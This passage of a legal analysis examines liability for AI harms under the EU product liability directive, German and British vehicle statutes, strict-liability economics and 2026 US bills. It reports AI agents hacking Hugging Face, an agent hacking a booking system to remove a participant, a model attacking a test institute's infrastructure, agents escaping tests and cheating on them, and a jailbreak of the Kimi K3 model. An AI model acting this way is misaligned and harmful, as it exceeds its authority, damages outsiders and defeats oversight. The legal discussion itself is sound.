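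Mixed personal and professional use leads to odd results. If a faulty AI agent ruins a laptop that a teacher uses both at school and at home, she can claim for the laptop but not for the lesson plans stored on it. She can also claim for her holiday photos, but if she can restore them from a free backup, she has no financial loss to recover.

The directive does not cover pure economic loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own. Of the four victims of one careless developer, only the patient who received the wrong dose has a product claim. For claimants who do qualify, the directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage and no longer lets states cap a manufacturer's total liability.

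The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes an open-source model as a hobby is exempt, but a company that builds that model into its product is liable for the model's defects. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is unclear whether a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services is acting commercially. Januschewsky thinks the business context matters more than the lack of a price, which seems the better reading.

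Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still uses that wording. This left products launched on that day under neither directive, because the old one covered only earlier products. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. A chatbot released in 2025 could still come under the new rules if a later update changes it substantially.

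### A product claim over the July 2026 incident

Hugging Face would have no claim under the directive, for several independent reasons. It is a company, and its servers and datasets were for professional use. Its data was copied rather than destroyed or corrupted, a distinction the recitals make expressly. The attack also happened five months before the new rules start to apply.

Suppose the same thing happens in 2027 and the agents also wipe a private user's family photos. She is a natural person and the directive covers her loss, so the question would be whether the model was ever placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI never meant to release its research model, so that model was not on the market.

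"Putting into service" means the first commercial use in the EU of a product that has not been on the market. Someone who develops a product for their own use can be a manufacturer, so a hospital that builds its own diagnostic system and uses it on patients in Lyon is liable like any other manufacturer. But a laboratory test is hard to describe as commercial use, since its purpose is to find out what the model does. The recitals mention lifts, machinery and medical devices, which people put into service to do a job. Even if a court accepted testing as commercial use, the testing would have to take place in the EU.

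The photo owner could have a stronger claim if the agents included a model already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was. OpenAI would answer that it had tested the model without its usual filters, so customers could never have bought the system that did the damage. OpenAI would have to prove this, because the manufacturer bears the burden of showing that it did not put the product on the market. Its answer looks convincing if the claim rests on the missing filters, but weaker if the attack came from a tendency, shared by the public version, to cheat on tests.

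She might have a stronger claim against the company that stored the photos. If a security hole made its software less safe than the public could expect, the software was defective, and an outside agent's exploitation of the hole would not reduce the company's liability. A hacked company could therefore have to compensate its customers but be unable to recover its own losses under the directive.

For those losses, the company would have to rely on national law, which for a negligent developer usually means the general clause. The directive does not affect fault-based claims. French law may also allow a strict liability claim. In 2009, in a case about a hospital generator that caught fire, the Court of Justice let French courts apply the old strict liability rules to professional property. France could probably do the same under the new directive, because such losses are outside its scope.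 The claim would still require a product that someone had put on the market or into service.

The French rule on things in one's custody has the opposite limitation. In 2018 the Court of Cassation held that a victim cannot use it to sue a producer over a product already in circulation, because such a claim concerns a safety defect and belongs under product liability. The rule may therefore cover harm from a prototype that never left the laboratory but not harm from a chatbot on sale.

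### Germany is ready and Austria is not

The German government sent its product liability bill (paper 21/4297) to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in February 2026. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag adopted it on 8 October and that the new act appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. The act takes effect on 9 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, notes that it is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989 and expects that the courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

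Disclosure was a main point of dispute at the legal affairs committee's hearing in April. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) put the need to "preserve procedural fairness" in the disclosure rules at the top of their demands in their written statement to the committee, *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In *Product liability extended*, they also say they expect more people to sue. The industry federation BDI (2026) complained that the reform tilts a balanced system against industry and invites abusive lawsuits, and asked for a narrow interpretation and stronger protection of trade secrets. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the federal states, had already pointed out the burden on manufacturers, particularly component makers.

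The government expected much less upheaval, estimating in its bill that disclosure will cost companies across Germany about €26,000 a year in total, enough for roughly 100 hours of a lawyer's time. That seems far too low if even one claimant asks how a developer trained its model. But the industry's fear of mass litigation is hard to reconcile with rules that require a plausible claim before any disclosure. German courts alone also cannot adopt the narrow interpretation that the BDI wants, because the Court of Justice has the final say on what the directive means.

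Austria will almost certainly be late in adopting the new rules. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill, according to Januschewsky. He advises software makers to act as if the rules already applied.

A victim in Austria could not rely on the directive against a private company, because an EU directive that a state has failed to adopt does not bind private companies. Austrian judges would have to interpret the existing act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. The act defines a product as a movable physical thing, and that definition is hard to apply to an agent on a company's servers. The family with the burst pipes might have to sue the Austrian state for adopting the law too late, or prove under the general rules that the heating company was careless.

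## Special statutes and strict liability for dangerous AI

If a driverless car had damaged the Austrian family's house, they would not have to rely on the new directive or prove carelessness. Austria, like Germany, has a statute that makes the keeper of a car liable for accidents in its operation, however well anyone drove. Legislatures have been writing rules like this for new machines for almost two centuries. Prussia made railway companies liable without fault in 1838, and Germany did the same for keepers of cars in 1909.

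### The keeper of a driverless taxi

Under § 7 of the German Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle must pay compensation for any death, injury or property damage that its operation causes. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense, which for a driverless taxi is normally the taxi company. The keeper escapes liability only by proving force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event from outside road traffic, such as a landslide. A software error comes from the car, so it is not force majeure.

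Suppose a driverless taxi in Hamburg turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. She has to prove her injury and its link to the taxi's operation, and the number plate leads her to the keeper. She does not have to prove:

- that anyone was careless
- that anyone could have foreseen the turn
- that the software was defective, or why it made the car turn
- which of the companies behind the car made the mistake

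The German parliament amended the act in 2017 for cars that partly drive themselves and in 2021 for cars without a driver. Both times it kept the main rule in § 7 and adjusted the rules around it. Slow vehicles are normally exempt from § 7, but since 2021 the exemption has not applied while they are driving themselves. A driverless car also needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely, and the keeper must insure that person too.

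The act limits what the keeper owes. For deaths and injuries in one accident, the maximum is €10 million if the car was driving itself, twice the figure for an ordinary car. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, explain that strict liability usually limits the amount or types of loss a victim can recover, so a victim who has lost more must also bring a fault-based claim to recover the rest. § 7 does not cover pure economic loss. If the taxi breaks down and blocks a street for a day, the shops there cannot use § 7 to claim their lost sales.

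### The British insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 instead makes the insurer directly liable to the victims when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victims include the person in the driving seat, who could not claim under ordinary motor insurance for an accident that was nobody else's fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was responsible. The victim does not have to wait while two companies with lawyers and experts argue about the software. An insurer that handles hundreds of accidents involving the same model can also see patterns that no single victim could.

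The victim still has to show that the car was driving itself. This matters less because the same insurer usually pays if a human was driving, although the victim then has to prove that the human was careless. An insurer can refuse to pay an owner who tampered with the software or ignored an update he knew was critical for safety, but still has to pay the other victims.

Cars suit this kind of statute unusually well because they have number plates, their owners already have to insure them, and one accident rarely hurts more than a few people. AI agents have no equivalent of a number plate, and a company attacked by one may see only traffic from a large cloud provider. A similar statute for agents would first need a way to identify who runs them.

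The legislature would also have to decide who counts as the keeper. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another participant. Under a rule like § 7, the Australian would probably be the keeper, although he could not inspect the agent or buy ordinary insurance for what it did.

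### Harm that remains after reasonable care

Some accidents happen even when everyone is careful, and a fault rule leaves those losses with the victims. The usual argument for shifting them, as Buiten and colleagues give it, is that the person who carries on a dangerous activity created the risk and profits from it. Economists also make an argument about incentives.

Suppose that a developer wants to test how well its agents can hack, and that the results are worth €60,000 to it. Even with all reasonable care, there is a 1% chance that the agents will escape and cause other people a loss of €10 million. The expected loss is:

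1% × €10,000,000 = €100,000

On average, the test costs society €40,000 more than it is worth. The developer took reasonable care, so it would owe nothing under a fault rule and would run the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay €100,000 for a test worth €60,000, so it would cancel.

In theory, a court could reach the same result under a fault rule by applying Hand's formula to the decision to run the test at all. Courts rarely do this. In a driving case, for example, they ask whether the driver was careful, but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making. A judge also has no good way to learn what a test is worth to a developer. Strict liability lets the developer, which knows the test's value, decide whether to run it.

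Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that nobody uses yet. Suppose its engineers could build better isolation for €20,000 and cut the chance of an escape to 0.3%. No other company has anything similar, so a court would probably not find the developer careless for not having it. Under strict liability, the isolation would cut the expected payment from €100,000 to €30,000, so the developer would build it, run the test and gain €10,000 overall.

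The argument's weak point is its assumption that the developer gets all the benefits. If the results also gave other companies €50,000 of benefit by helping them fix security flaws, the test would be worth €110,000 in total and should go ahead, but strict liability would still stop it. This is a serious objection for AI, since many of the people who benefit from it pay little or nothing. The standard reply is that it is unfair to make a few victims pay for public benefits, so the public should pay for them, for example through subsidies, but this works only if someone pays the subsidies.

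### When the loss is larger than the company

If the agents of a developer with €1 million in assets cause a €10 million loss, the developer goes bankrupt and the victims recover a tenth of their losses. At a 1% chance of that loss, the developer's expected liability is therefore 1% × €1,000,000 = €10,000 instead of €100,000, so it runs the test.

Legislatures deal with this by requiring insurance. If the developer has to insure the full €10 million, an insurer that knows the risk will charge at least €100,000, and the test is again not worth running. A duty to insure only €3 million would not be enough, because the premium would be about €30,000 and the developer would still risk only its own €1 million, so it would expect to pay about €40,000 in total.

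| Liability rule | Developer's assets | Expected payment | Does it run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with reasonable care | Any | €0 | Yes |
| Strict liability | Over €10 million | €100,000 | No |
| Strict liability | €1 million | €10,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability and €3 million of insurance | €1 million | €40,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability and €10 million of insurance | €1 million | €100,000 | No |

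All of this depends on whether an insurer can estimate the 1%. Car insurers can draw on millions of accidents, but very few agents have escaped from tests. Soyer and Tettenborn warn that liability in a very new field without claims experience may make developers essentially uninsurable. American insurers are already cautious, and since January 2026 standard policy forms have allowed them to exclude harm from generative AI. If nobody will sell the insurance, a duty to buy it amounts to a ban. That might be the right result for the test in the example, but the availability of insurance would be a poor basis for deciding whether a hospital may use a diagnostic tool.

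The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a partial solution for the American nuclear industry. Each reactor operator buys as much private insurance as it can get, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The few companies that build the most advanced AI models could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety. But the nuclear operators' liability ends at the limit, so victims or taxpayers pay for any damage beyond it.

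Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed another way to deal with losses that nobody could pay. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to being much worse, even if nobody acted maliciously. Suppose the hacking test also carries a 10% risk of a minor escape that costs someone €100,000. The small developer could not pay €9 million of the larger loss, and the expected value of that unpaid part is €90,000. If a court added €900,000 to the award after every minor escape, the developer would expect to pay an extra 10% × €900,000 = €90,000, which equals the expected unpaid loss.

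Under this proposal, a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be acceptable. Germany does not have punitive damages.

### Naming the dangerous systems

A legislature that wants strict liability for AI has to specify which AI it covers. It can name particular risks, as with cars, and add others once their dangers are clear. Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, favours this step-by-step approach. Companies know in advance whether the rule applies to them, and insurers know what they are covering. The drawback is that people hurt by anything not yet on the list cannot rely on strict liability, as happened to the spectator injured by the Zeppelin in 1908.

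A general clause of strict liability lets courts deal with new dangers without waiting for a special statute. The Czech Civil Code makes anyone who runs a particularly dangerous operation liable for the damage it causes. An operation is particularly dangerous if serious damage can't reasonably be ruled out in advance, even with proper care. A Czech court could apply this clause to an AI system, but a small company that uses an AI agent for bookkeeping can't be sure whether a court would do so, and may not find out until after the damage is done.

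As Soyer and Tettenborn describe it, the European Parliament's 2020 proposal would have imposed strict liability for AI systems on a high-risk list, which a committee of experts would update. Operators of other systems would have had to prove that they were not at fault. Some strict liability would also have applied to untried systems that repeatedly caused serious harm. Soyer and Tettenborn reject the scheme, partly because it would be hard to know where it applied. They would base the rule on the kind of harm, with strict liability only for death and personal injury, and perhaps for property damaged by self-driving vehicles.

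Their rule is easy to apply, since everybody can tell a broken leg from a lost contract. It also protects the people least able to bear the loss. But it would do nothing about agents that mostly damage data and bank accounts.

### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

American judges already have a general category of this kind. It goes back to the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. English courts later confined the rule to escapes from land, while American courts developed it into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care,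 and is not in common use.

Weil argues that courts should put the training and deployment of the most advanced AI systems in this category. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, makes a similar case, citing AI companies' own reports that their models are getting better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect. Under strict liability, judges would not have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care requires, and the companies could no longer leave others to pay for their accidents. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the whole loss.

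Porcaro admits that the physical harm requirement is an obstacle, because courts have applied the category to injuries and property damage but hardly ever to stolen data or lost money. He thinks courts could extend the category, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects. An attack that shut down a hospital would be a good first case, but the attack on Hugging Face would not.

The requirement that reasonable care be insufficient is a bigger obstacle to strict liability than he acknowledges. In 1979, a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. In 1990, a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable (*Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid*). Judge Posner reasoned that careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate.

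OpenAI could say the same about the July 2026 incident. Porcaro calls it a "perfect example" because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But that is evidence that OpenAI was careless, and only weak evidence of what would have happened if it had been careful. His better evidence is a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that one model tried to break into the institute's own test infrastructure.

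Statements by AI executives may be even better evidence that ordinary care is not enough. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, cites an Axios report that leading executives and researchers "believe a major incident is inevitable", though the report gave no specific sources. A company whose managers believe this would find it awkward to tell a court that ordinary care is sufficient. Hawthorne similarly argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to outsiders, companies have to ask whether negligence is an adequate framework.

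Whether advanced AI is in common use depends on how a court describes the activity. Huge numbers of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and fewer still test them with the safety filters off.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. The older version of the Restatement, which many state courts still follow, lists an activity's value to the community as one of the factors in that decision. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. His prediction seems right for AI in general, but a court could more easily impose strict liability on a narrower category of activity, such as testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet.

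Even then, strict liability would cover only harm from the danger that made the activity abnormally dangerous. In 1954 the Supreme Court of Washington rejected a strict liability claim by a mink farmer whose animals had killed their young because distant blasting frightened them. Blasting is abnormally dangerous because of flying debris and shaking ground, and frightening animals is a different risk. The same limit would apply to a company that was strictly liable for its AI agents' hacking.

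### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants state legislatures to settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that declares the development, training and release of frontier AI models an abnormally dangerous activity. Frontier models here are general-purpose models from companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. The developer would be strictly liable if such a model caused catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

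- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness of at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months

A victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously, or rely on arbitration clauses or liability limits in its terms of service. A contract that made a customer cover the developer's liability would be void. The summary of the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proof of negligence an impossible burden when the relevant choices are locked inside a few laboratories.

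The thresholds produce odd results. If an agent's attack on a hospital network kills patients, their families have to prove fault unless at least 100 die. The bill also counts deaths from all of one developer's models over twelve months. The parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot might therefore not have to prove fault, but only if they could prove that the same company's models had caused 99 other deaths in that period.

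According to the summary, frontier AI development counts as ultrahazardous only when it causes catastrophic harm, but the bill's declaration has no such limit. The bill also preserves all other claims. A company with a $10 million loss could therefore argue that the legislature had classified frontier AI development as ultrahazardous under common law for all purposes. The drafters should probably clarify whether they intended the limit.

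The bill does not require insurance. This seems a mistake, because the bill applies only to losses so large that even a rich developer might be unable to pay. It does at least stop a developer from moving its riskiest work into a small subsidiary, since companies under common control count as developers if they manage the work together.

According to Ramakrishnan, fault-based liability means that a developer who investigates a danger creates evidence against itself. Strict liability would also reduce this problem, because the developer's knowledge would no longer decide the case, though its records could still help a victim prove causation.

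The Future of Life Institute's companion proposal, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would bring AI models under the states' existing product liability laws. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would also classify AI systems as products and let people sue in product liability under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Victims would still have to prove a defect.

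### The Senate's autumn

Pressure on Congress grew after the July 2026 incident. In mid-September, senators were discussing a federal duty of care for AI developers and a power for the commerce secretary to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its wording, the override could block state laws like the institute's model bill.

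On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, wanted companies to answer for agents they had made "in a reckless kind of way". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that state tort law was flexible enough to be a basis for holding AI companies accountable. But he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, and warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent because legislators wrote them for human criminals. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more concerned about falling behind China.

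The day before, AI executives had signed a list of safety commitments at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". Nobody can sue over a moral obligation, but a court could use the list as evidence of what a careful AI company does.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act on about 1 October, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in two ways. People who operate an agent would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that the agent could hack. Both would face criminal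 and civil liability, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

This is fault liability, and for developers it is close to ordinary negligence. It would still help a company in Hugging Face's position more than strict liability for physical harm would. The hacking statute already lets victims claim the cost of investigating an attack and restoring their systems without showing property damage, and the amendment would remove the need to prove that a human meant to break in. Prison for what may be no more than carelessness is likely to be controversial.

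House Democrats have a separate plan, the CLAIM Act, which Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed to help outsiders take AI developers to court (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It was still a draft when she presented it on 7 October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

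### The Illinois bill that would have limited liability

In contrast, an Illinois bill would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in February 2026. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

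To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol before releasing the model, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill listed the topics the protocol had to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but did not set a minimum level of safety for the model.

Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital network and 120 patients die. The developer followed its published protocol but carelessly left out a test that any competent rival would have run. The families would have a claim against the developer under ordinary negligence law, but SB 3444 would have barred it. Families could still have sued if 60 patients had been killed or seriously injured, so causing more harm could have reduced the developer's liability.

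OpenAI supported the bill, saying that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses, and warning against a patchwork of state requirements (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). The bill's publication requirements have some value, but California already imposes similar ones without granting immunity in return. A developer that can't be sued for negligence also has less reason to write a demanding protocol.

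The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May after it missed several deadlines, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. In July, Illinois adopted a different law that requires independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, that law doesn't give private people a right to sue, but it doesn't give developers immunity either.

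| Proposal | Who would be liable | What the victim must prove besides harm and cause | Which harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers | Nothing about fault or defect | Catastrophic only |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Missing safeguards (developer) or knowledge (operator) | Hacking |
| AI LEAD Act | Makers of AI systems | A defect | Harm from AI products |
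| SB 3444 (stalled) | Frontier developers | Intent or recklessness, if the developer published its documents | Critical only |

### Open models and small firms

Kahn lists several objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it could push AI companies into their customers' markets. On the last point, a developer that has to pay for harm its customers cause with its model will prefer to do the work itself, where it can control the risk. A start-up that builds legal software on someone else's model could find its supplier raising prices, refusing certain uses or becoming a competitor. The institute's bill exempts such start-ups from liability, but it cannot protect them from these changes by their suppliers.

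Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint, because they can't monitor the copies, withdraw them or charge for each use. Strict liability would make them bear the risk of everything that strangers do with the model, while the benefits go to researchers, small companies and competitors, who pay nothing. It might therefore stop publication even where the total benefits exceed the expected harm. On the other hand, a release that nobody can undo is riskier, whether or not the model is free.

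The institute's bill holds a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derived model for five years. It is unclear whether this special rule adds to the general rule or limits it. The general rule has no foreseeability requirement and no five-year limit, so if the special rule replaces it, developers who publish their weights would face narrower liability than those who keep control of them.

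A state law would also have trouble reaching foreign developers. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security company, got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and made it produce dangerous information about terrorism, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Suppose criminals used such a model on an American cloud service to shut down a power grid. The institute's bill would make Moonshot liable, but collecting a judgment in China would be very difficult, and the bill exempts the cloud company, so the victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence. Porcaro's version would let them sue the company that hosted the model, which has assets in the United States and could have cut the criminals off. But small hosting companies would then have to insure against their customers' crimes or stop offering the most capable open models.
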